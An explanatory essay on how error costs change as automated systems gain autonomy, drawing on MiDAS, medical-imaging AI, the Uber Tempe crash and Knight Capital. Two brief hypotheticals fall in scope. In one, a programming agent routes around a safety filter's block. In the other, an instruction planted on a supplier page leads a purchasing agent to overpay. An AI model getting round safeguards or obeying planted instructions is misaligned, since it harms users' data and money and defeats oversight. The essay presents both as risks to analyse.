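YouTube also made its mistakes less harmful. A removal normally brings a strike against the uploader's channel, and repeated strikes can close the channel. For videos that no person had reviewed, YouTube issued strikes only when it was very confident of a violation, and it put more staff on appeals. A creator who lost a video by mistake could therefore expect to keep the channel and perhaps get the video back sooner. In the terms used above, YouTube took more wrong actions but reduced *w*. Whether total harm to creators rose or fell depends on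 how much worse a strike is than a lost video, but even a mistaken removal without a strike probably does more harm than saving the reviewer's time does good.

The pandemic arrangement was temporary, and YouTube said it would send returning reviewers to the areas where they mattered most. Its later page *Our Policies* describes a mix of automated detection and human reporting, with appeals as a remedy for mistakes. In 2024, YouTube revised its reinstatement figures for one quarter of 2023 because of bugs in its reporting system.

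### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A creator can see that a video is missing, but many people whom Michigan's unemployment agency accused of fraud between 2013 and 2015 did not learn of the accusation until the state took their money.

The agency used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system flagged a claim, produced a questionnaire for the claimant, followed logic trees to reach a decision, issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money. Collection could mean intercepting a tax refund or taking part of someone's wages. Staff could carry out any of these steps except producing the questionnaire, but the system could also complete them all without staff. Claimants who did not return the questionnaire were found to have committed fraud, according to Justia's summary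 of a federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). People who had stopped checking for messages could therefore be found to have committed fraud without ever seeing the questionnaire.

Teddy Broe was one of them. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency sent its notices to an online account that he no longer checked because he no longer received benefits. It charged him more than $8,000 and intercepted his tax refunds before deciding in his favour. Grant Bauserman saw his notices and protested in time. The agency had billed him $19,910 in December 2014, and it took his tax refund the following June while the dispute was still unsettled. In September 2015 it declared its findings against him void, and he, like Broe, got his money back.

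The bills were so large because people falsely accused of fraud faced the same penalties as people who had committed it. According to the House Fiscal Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017), the penalty was four times the disputed amount if that was $500 or more, and twice the amount if it was less. Someone whom the system wrongly accused of obtaining $2,000 by fraud could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest of 1% a month. Penalties and interest went into a state fund, so a false positive could bring the state money until someone challenged it.

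In 2017, the state reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates those that the computer made alone from those in which it started the case and an investigator then took part:

| | Findings reviewed | Share the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
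| Computer, then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(A figure of 93% also circulates for the computer-only cases. It comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 of them, which the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

Investigators may have caught about 86% of the false alarms they reviewed. This estimate assumes that the flags in both groups were equally bad, with 85 out of every 100 wrong, and that investigators never released a genuine fraud. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, they must then have released about 73 of those 85 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining findings were still wrong because only 15 of every 100 flags were real fraud. But the agency did not allocate cases at random, and if investigators received the stronger cases, their catch rate was lower. The published figures can't be used to check this because they cover only people who received a penalty, not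 those the investigators cleared.

Some of the investigators' mistakes came from a rule that the whole agency followed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals as of about halfway through the review of cases involving staff. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have hidden earnings in March. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who applied the same rule as the software was unlikely to catch its mistake.

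The Talent Investment Agency found that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much more accurate at detecting overpayments than the 85% figure suggests. But it was very poor at detecting fraud, and the fraud finding brought the penalty. The state also reversed many wage-averaging cases because employers did not supply weekly records, so some of those reversals reflect a lack of evidence.

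The state reversed about 44,000 findings in all, none of which had been appealed. Appeals, which relied on the accused to discover and contest mistakes, resolved only 4,955 fraud cases over the same period and so corrected few of the mistakes.

The agency put the refunds at more than $20.8 million. In the partial review, it owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases. In the others, it had often not yet collected anything, but those people had still lived with a fraud finding and a debt. Bauserman's class action led to a further $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The claimants' lawyers said more than 3,000 people could share in it (Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, 2024). Many others could not, because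 the courts admitted only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022).

The settlement comes to about $450 for each of the 44,000 reversed findings, not counting the cost of the reviews and lawsuits. That amount is small compared with the bills that Bauserman and Broe received, and the settlement came about a decade after the mistakes. An agency that considered only its own eventual costs would have had little reason to pay for better checks.

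The automatic findings stopped in August 2015. Trained staff now review every potential fraud case, the agency sends notices by post as well as email, and it waits to collect while an appeal is pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A new law also barred the state from finding fraud without human verification (WKAR, 2017). For findings from July 2018, the legislature cut the usual penalty to the amount obtained, or one and a half times that for a repeat offence. A wrong accusation over $2,000 would now usually produce a bill of $4,000, including repayment, instead of $10,000, even if the error rate had stayed the same.

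### When autonomy makes a false positive cheaper

False positives do not always cost more as systems gain autonomy, because wrongly blocking an action can cost less than asking a person about it. Suppose a programming agent tries to delete a folder of temporary files, and a safety filter wrongly classes the command as dangerous. If the filter can only advise, the agent waits while its user leaves other work, reads the command and approves it, an interruption that might cost the user $1. If the filter can block commands, the agent gets a refusal and tries another way, perhaps deleting the files one at a time, for 5 cents of computing. These prices are invented, but an agent's retry could easily cost less than a person's attention.

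The mistake does little harm because the agent learns of the refusal at once and can do something about it, whereas Broe could not contest a notice he had never seen. No third party loses anything in the meantime, and the files are still there if the user wants to look at them.

The saving shrinks quickly if the agent has no other way to do the job. Suppose that one wrongful block in 50 ends a task worth $50. The average cost of a wrongful block then rises by $1 to $1.05, slightly more than the cost of asking the user. Retries also carry a risk. If the filter correctly blocked the command because the folder held the user's only copy of some work, an agent that looks for another way to delete the folder may find one that the filter misses.

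## How the cost of a false negative changes

A fraudulent payment that the software misses looks like any other until the cardholder reads a statement, whereas a customer whose payment is wrongly blocked has a reason to complain. The cost of the miss depends on whether anyone checks the payments that the software did not flag.

An analyst who inspects every payment finds 14 of the 20 frauds that the payment software misses, so the average miss costs $150 instead of $500. An analyst who only rechecks flagged payments finds none of the 20, so the average miss costs $500, the same as when the software blocks payments by itself.

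False negatives became expensive when people stopped reading the unflagged payments, while the software was still only advising. Letting it block payments later made false positives much more expensive. More generally, if other people find a share *g* of the system's misses in time, and a miss that stands costs *m*, a false negative costs (1 − *g*) × *m* on average. Autonomy raises this cost only if it lowers *g* or delays the discovery of misses, and an advisory system can do both.

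### Searching less where nothing is flagged

Suppose the company shows the software's flags to the analyst who reads every payment. Most payments now look safe because they have no flag. If the analyst skims those and finds only 4 of the 20 frauds the software missed, instead of 14, the average miss costs $400 rather than $150. The company still pays $40,000 for the analyst's reading.

Psychologists call this kind of slackened checking complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on it and found that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not prevent it. It leads to what *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave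 no alert. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the students whose alarm was prone to misses knew that it would often stay silent, so they had a reason to keep watching the gauge. People using a system that is nearly always right have no such reason, so making its misses rarer may make each one more harmful.

A mammography experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, shows how advice can increase one error while reducing the other. Radiologists judged 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI support:

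| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged (of 379) | 318 | 295 | 261 |
| Healthy women flagged (of 379) | 126 | 57 | 15 |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 23 more cancers and wrongly flagged 69 fewer women. If the error rates stayed the same in ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, there would be nearly 500 fewer false flags for each extra missed cancer. But the rates would differ, since radiologists had flagged only 34% of these examinations in the original screening, compared with 59% in the experiment without AI. The figures also don't show whether radiologists looked less carefully or saw something suspicious but deferred to the AI.

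Experience only partly protects people against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which very experienced mammogram readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

Evidence from routine work is harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Software from the company Vara tagged 57% of the scans as normal. Radiologists could read scans in a viewer that displayed the tag or in their usual one, which did not. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan with a visible normal tag and 67 seconds on the others.

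Among scans that the software considered normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer (20 in 154,891) and 0.23 per 1,000 when neither did (25 in 107,164). Complacency could explain the difference, but the numbers are small, and radiologists chose their viewer scan by scan, sometimes after seeing the software's tag in their work list. They also recalled slightly more women with normal-tagged scans for further tests when they used the AI viewer (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which doesn't look like a lack of vigilance.

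Reading such scans faster may even be sensible. Radiologists found cancer in only about one in 5,800 of them, and they can spend the time saved on scans that need it.

People may also be more willing to contradict an AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the odds that a second reader corrected a mistaken first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%).

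### Who looks at the scans that the software passes

Medical imaging offers a comparison between arrangements that differ mainly in this respect:

| Arrangement | Who looks at what the software passes | Share of disease detected |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports mammogram readers | One radiologist | 80.5%, against 73.8% without AI |
| AI clears normal mammograms | Nobody | 75.3%, against 76.7% with two readers (simulated) |
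| AI clears normal chest X-rays | Nobody | 97.8% across 11 studies |
| AI screens for diabetic eye disease | Nobody until the next yearly test | 87.2% |

The last column shows sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the whole arrangement detects. Comparisons between diseases mean little because the mammography figures include cancers that appeared after a clear scan, whereas most chest X-ray studies compare the software with radiologists' readings of the same image and so cannot count disease that the radiologists also missed.

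The first row comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading work by 44%.

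The better test of missed cases is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Even an 18% increase would meet the trial's requirement that AI not raise the rate by more than 20%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

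The AI arrangement found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers, which appear between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from the extra detections at screening. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper states more confidently that the extra detections helped patients, because most of the tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

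Not every interval cancer reflects a screening mistake, either. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 46 women with such cancers and judged that 8 cancers had been overlooked and 19 scans had been clear.

MASAI is good evidence for replacing the second reader on low-scoring scans. It cannot show what happens when no radiologist reads a scan, because a radiologist saw every scan in the trial. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, addressed that question using old Norwegian mammograms whose outcomes were known. If the software had cleared the least suspicious 70% with no reader, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, and sensitivity would have fallen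 from 76.7% to 75.3%. It would have missed 21 if it had cleared 50%, and 423 if it had cleared 90%. Both radiologists had marked 12 of the 107 as at least moderately suspicious, so some of the cancers the software missed would have been fairly obvious to a person.

The same software also gave high scores to cancers that people had missed. The most suspicious 3% of scans included 344 of the 1,812 interval cancers, more than three times the number missed by clearing 70% of scans. A high score would not have led to an earlier diagnosis for all of these women, since doctors had recalled 21 of those in the most suspicious 1% for tests at the time and found them healthy.

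The German results were similar. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, instead of 17.6% more, and would have recalled 15% fewer women. The extra cancers came partly from a "safety net", which alerted radiologists when they had cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious. It led to 204 diagnoses, compared with the 20 cancers that radiologists found among normal-tagged scans. To find those 20, they recalled 1,905 women. At 39 seconds a scan, one radiologist would need about 84 hours of reading to find each cancer.

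These figures make a good case for leaving the scans unread, but they include only the software's misses that a radiologist noticed. The other misses will surface as interval cancers, which the German researchers had not yet counted. Some of those researchers also worked for Vara. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist.

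### How a poor system can look safe

Chest X-rays are further along. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled 11 studies of software that sorts normal X-rays from abnormal ones and consider it ready for use. The three largest show why the choice of measure matters:

| Study location | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among them | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
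|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 315,491 | 290 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.10% | 33.3% |

In all three, about one cleared X-ray in 1,000 was abnormal, but the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays it was given. Its clearances were usually right because only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. A hospital that judged a system by how often its "normal" reports were correct could easily overlook the missed cases. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which negative results for a collapsed lung were right 99.7% of the time although the software detected only three of the four cases.

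The Russian result looks too good for a different reason. It comes from the reviewers' own study, and their table lists 45% of the X-rays as abnormal and no false positives. According to the review, the usual share of abnormal X-rays is between 1% and 20%. The reviewers seem to have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear, which would make the share of disease missed seem much smaller than it was.

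An autonomous system's misses are also hard to count after its launch. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals normally detect reporting errors by comparing radiologists' opinions, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the X-rays. They suggest sending a random selection of cleared X-rays to a radiologist. The software may also lack context about the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. UK rules currently require a human to sign off every report, so hospitals there could not adopt autonomous reporting.

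Autonomous screening is already established for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system called IDx-DR to give results without a specialist. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) compared the software's results for 819 patients with expert grading of more detailed images. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

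The system sends home one in eight patients who have the disease, and nobody checks them. The next test is the main limit on the damage, since the disease usually develops slowly. If the errors in successive years were independent, the system would miss fewer than 2% of patients with the disease twice in a row. But the same software examines the same eyes each time, so it may well repeat its mistake, and some patients won't come back for another test.

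### The crash in Tempe

In driving there is no next test. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to develop self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed the last seconds:

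| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else |
| 1.2 | The software classed her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised the danger, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently |
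| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked only afterwards.

The sensors had worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. These flaws caused a delay of more than four seconds that was unrelated to preventing false alarms.

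Uber's engineers worried that their self-driving car would brake hard or swerve for hazards that weren't there, so they had the software wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If full braking could still prevent the collision after the wait, the software was to brake. If braking could only make the impact less severe, the software was to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, leaving the rest to the operator. The operator was therefore responsible for the emergencies with the least time left. In the Tempe crash, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alarm gave the operator only 0.2 seconds, and drivers usually need a second or more to react to a surprise.

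The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. The Safety Board named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The right decision threshold for such a design depends heavily on how alert the operator is. Suppose, with invented figures, that needless hard braking costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. A car without an operator should brake when the probability of a collision is above about 0.1%. If an alert operator prevents 99% of the collisions that the software would otherwise allow, a false negative costs only 10 on average, and the threshold rises to about 9%. If the operator is watching a phone, the right threshold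 falls back to about 0.1%, but the car still brakes only above 9%. Because it brakes smoothly and raises few false alarms, the operator's job seems less necessary.

Inattention of this kind is easy to foresee. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Tesla's then president, who tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 and became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile, since a car that brakes for shadows can cause a collision behind it. But in Tempe it raised the risk of missed hazards, and Uber relied on an operator to catch them who had little to do for most of the journey and almost no time to act before the crash.

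After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking would only reduce the force of an impact. It also put a second operator back in the car.

### When nobody else would have looked

The Volvo had its own emergency braking that needed no decision from the driver, but Uber had disabled it while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with the feature on, varying how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. A manufacturer's simulation is far from proof that a car is safe, but giving the car the autonomy to brake by itself would probably have made the Uber software's miss much less harmful, because the human was too slow to correct it.

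Delay has a similar effect in medicine. Nash and colleagues report that around 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report and that the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. While an X-ray waits to be read, a patient with an early tumour is no better off than if it had been misread. Software that cleared some of the normal X-rays would let radiologists reach the others sooner. The gain could be modest, because in the studies they cite, software with sensitivity above 99% correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal X-rays.

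In eye screening, many patients never reach a specialist. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all of the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the referral group.

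A specialist who never made a mistake would therefore have found disease in at most about 22% of the affected patients in the second group. If the software were as accurate for young people as it was for adults in the earlier trial, it would detect disease in about 87% of those in the first group. Only 64% of patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist, so these figures suggest that about 56% of affected patients would reach one. That is more than twice as many as by the usual route, even though the software misses one case in eight and nobody checks the patients it clears.

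## Is the relation between autonomy and error cost linear?

Dropping the analyst who rechecked flags raised the payment company's total cost from $16,300 to $21,880. If the analyst instead rechecked a random half of the flags, 139 of them, the software would block the other 139 payments by itself. The total cost would then be $19,090, exactly halfway between the two figures.

Arithmetic guarantees this result. Let *a* be the unreviewed share, which here is the fraction of flags that block a payment without anyone checking them. If a flag costs C₀ on average with review and C₁ without it, then:

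Expected cost per flag = (1 − *a*) × C₀ + *a* × C₁ = C₀ + *a* × (C₁ − C₀)

This is a straight line, and each extra percentage point of *a* adds about $56 to the company's total. It stays straight as long as the unreviewed flags are like the reviewed ones and how one flag is handled doesn't affect the cost of another.

Even when the relation is linear, cost is not proportional to autonomy, because the company already loses $16,300 when the analyst reviews everything. Doubling *a* from 25% to 50% therefore raises the total cost by only 8%.

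The five steps from informing to acting alone can't replace *a* in this sum because they are only ranked, with no defined distances between them. The unreviewed share does have a unit, but its size depends on what is counted. Software that handles every payment under $50 without review might handle 90% of the payments but 30% of the money, and a cost that rises linearly with one share may not rise linearly with the other.

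### Easy cases first

When deciding which flags to leave unreviewed, most companies would start with those the software rates most likely to be fraud, rather than choose at random. Suppose the 70 highest-rated flags contain 50 frauds and 20 honest payments, and the other 208 contain 30 frauds and 178 honest payments. As before, the analyst releases 90% of the honest payments and 10% of the frauds in each group.

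| Flags that block without review | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $16,300 |
| The 70 most suspicious | $14,600 |
| All 278 | $21,880 |

Among the first 70 flags, the analyst clears 18 honest customers, worth $1,080, but also releases five frauds, which cost $2,500. The analyst's time costs another $280. The company therefore saves $1,700 by not reviewing these flags. Ending review of the remaining flags as well adds $7,280 in costs.

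A company that measured only the first change would find that automating a quarter of its flags had cut costs. If it extended that trend in a straight line, it would expect a total of about $9,500 at full autonomy. This is less than half the real figure because its measurements, though correct, would come from the easiest cases.

### Losing the last effective check

The unreviewed share is also the same whether analysts review flags carefully or only glance at them. Suppose two analysts check every flag in turn, and each independently catches 90% of the false positives. Of the 198 false positives, only about two become wrongful blocks, at a cost of $119. With one analyst, about 20 do, at $1,188, and with none, all 198 do, at $11,880. Removing the first analyst adds about $1,100 and removing the second adds ten times as much, although *a* stays at zero until the second is removed.

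By contrast, removing review changes little where the review was already nominal. If an analyst caught only 5% of false positives, the software was already working nearly alone. A company that removed that analyst might conclude from the small change that its software was ready to work without review, but the result would not show what would happen if it removed an analyst who read the flags.

### When an error spoils later work

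Agents that carry out long tasks break the other condition, because what happens at one step affects the next. If an agent errs with probability ε at each of *n* steps, the expected number of errors is *n*ε, which is linear in *n*. The chance of at least one error is different:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies this formula to chains of agents that pass a task along. If each handover has a 3% chance of losing the user's intention, the chance of losing it somewhere in the chain is 14.1% for five handovers and 26.3% for ten. The text describes the loss as compounding, but doubling the number of handovers less than doubles the chance of loss. The curve flattens as the chain grows because a probability can't exceed 100%.

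The right measure of error cost depends on the task. If each error does separate harm, as when an agent files 100 unrelated invoices, the measure is the expected number of errors. If a single error ruins the whole result, as in a long calculation with one correct answer, it is the chance of at least one error. Under either measure, error cost does not accelerate as autonomy increases.

For that, early errors have to spoil later steps. An agent may take an account to be in dollars when it is in yen, and then do ten more calculations on that basis. Suppose that it errs at 3% of steps, that each error makes every following step wrong too, and that this goes on until a person reviews a step, notices the problem and puts the work back on course. The table compares this with errors that affect only their own step:

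| A person reviews | Unreviewed share | Wrong steps per 100, if errors stay contained | Wrong steps per 100, if errors spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second step | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Every fifth step | 80% | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Every tenth step | 90% | 2.7 | 12.5 |
| Every twentieth step | 95% | 2.9 | 24.0 |

Raising autonomy by only five percentage points, from 90% to 95%, doubles how long an error can spread and nearly doubles the number of wrong steps, even though the agent's accuracy is the same in every row. Real agents would fall between the two columns, because some mistakes become apparent when the next step fails, and the agent may then correct them without help.

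### One flaw repeated

An error can also recur without one step depending on another. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without approval. A supplier's catalogue page contains a planted instruction to treat a rival's prices as unavailable. The agent follows it and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were for the maximum amount, the company would have overpaid by about 330,000 rupees in total.

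A person who reviewed some of these orders beforehand could do more than stop the ones under review. Having spotted one bad order, the reviewer could find the cause and prevent the rest. If the company picks orders for review at random, and the reviewer always recognises a bad one, the average number of bad orders that go through is:

| Unreviewed share | Reviewer only stops the order under review | Reviewer stops all later ones too |
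|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1 |
| 90% | 36 | 9 |
| 95% | 38 | 17 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 |

The values in the right-hand column rise slowly at first and then very fast. Ending the last 10% of reviews more than quadruples the damage. When flaws repeat, reviewing even a small share of orders therefore prevents a disproportionate amount of damage.

This depends on whether the reviewer can see the problem. If the planted text also persuades the reviewer that the rival's goods are unavailable, reading more orders will not help. People and software make some of the same mistakes, as the Claude Code experiment showed, and a reviewer who overlooks a flaw once is likely to overlook it again.

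Errors that share a cause need not cost more on average than independent ones. Suppose a system handles 1,000 honest payments a day and wrongly blocks 1% of them. If the errors are independent, it blocks about ten on a typical day. If they all come from one flaw that blocks every payment on one day in 100, the average is still ten a day, or $600 at $60 each. But 1,000 wrongful blocks on the same day may cost more than 100 times as much as ten. If the company's staff can sort out 20 a day at $60 each, and each one beyond that costs $200, the average rises to about $1,970 a day with the shared flaw and stays at about $600 without it. An organisation that tracks only average error rates would see no difference between the two systems until the day the flaw appeared.

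### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Reviewers can stop a repeated error only if they act before it does its damage. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, traced the loss in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) to a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router followed fixed rules and had not learned from data, but it sent orders without anyone approving them.

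Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. The function was meant to stop sending orders once a customer had received all the requested shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and never retested the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function ran. It treated filled orders as unfilled and kept trading, and each further trade was a wrong action.

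The server produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. The average loss was about $115 per trade, which is insignificant for a firm of Knight's size, but the number of trades made the total loss large.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff watched a large position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop the router. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, and by the time someone took a minute to react, the positions would have been nearly $150 million over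 the limit.

The cost of a repeated error is roughly the speed at which the system acts, times how long it runs before someone stops it, times the harm of each action. Greater autonomy can increase both the speed and the delay, since a system that does not wait for people may also have fewer people watching it. If both double and the harm of each action stays the same, the cost roughly quadruples. The SEC has said that automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

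However, the case does not show how quickly cost rises with autonomy. Knight did not give the router more freedom that morning, so the loss is a data point for only one level of autonomy. The $460 million is also not the whole cost, or even a clear minimum, because the trades moved share prices, giving some other investors worse prices and others better ones.

### Splitting the loss into three factors

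Knight Capital is also the main example in an attempt to turn such cases into a formula. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from a decision as:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. For example, a hypothetical lender handles 1,000 applications a month, with failures in 3% of them and an average loss of $50,000 per harmful failure. With little review, 85% of failures lead to harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With more review, 15% do, and the expected loss falls to $225,000.

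Separating the factors is useful because different people control them. Developers can make the model fail less often, and the organisation that uses it can stop more failures before they take effect. When nearly every failure takes effect, improving review may be cheaper than improving the model.

Srivastava and Sah do not settle whether cost is linear in autonomy (A). Their formula is linear in the probability that a failure leads to harm, but they leave open how that probability changes with A. It could rise steadily, follow an S-shaped curve or jump at a threshold. Their scale makes this harder to discover, since A is the highest of three scores: who decides, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. Two systems can therefore have the same A for different reasons. In their examples, they assign the same 15% chance of harm to the lender, where A =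 0.1, and to Knight, where A = 0.3.

The formula also assumes that the failure probability does not depend on autonomy. This is reasonable when a company changes only who approves a finished model's output, but it can fail even then. Software that blocks payments by itself needs a higher threshold than software whose flags an analyst checks, and raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Autonomous decisions will also have a lower failure rate if the company automates easy cases first. For an agent whose errors spread, the failure rate rises as reviews become less frequent.

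Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that high automation could prompt a company to test a system more carefully, or could expose the system to more unusual cases. They suggest that it may have discouraged testing at Knight. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, but that does not establish whether automation was the reason.

If all three factors depend on autonomy, modest changes in each can multiply into a large change in expected loss. In the lending example, the chance that a failure takes effect rises by a factor of 5.7 between the two arrangements. If severity also doubled because people discovered the harm later, and failures became 50% more common, the expected loss would be 17 times as high. A lower failure rate, through better testing for instance, would reduce the expected loss.

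Another limitation is that the formula fits wrong actions much better than failures to act. The proofs assume that harm occurs only when the system carries out a faulty output, but failing to act can also cause harm, as when software overlooks a fraud or when the Uber car failed to brake in Tempe.

Srivastava and Sah then use it to estimate Knight's failure probability. They put the loss at $440 million, the maximum exposure at $500 million and the chance that a failure leads to harm at 0.9. Dividing 440 by 0.9 × 500 gives about 0.98, which they interpret as near-certain failure each time Knight deployed software.

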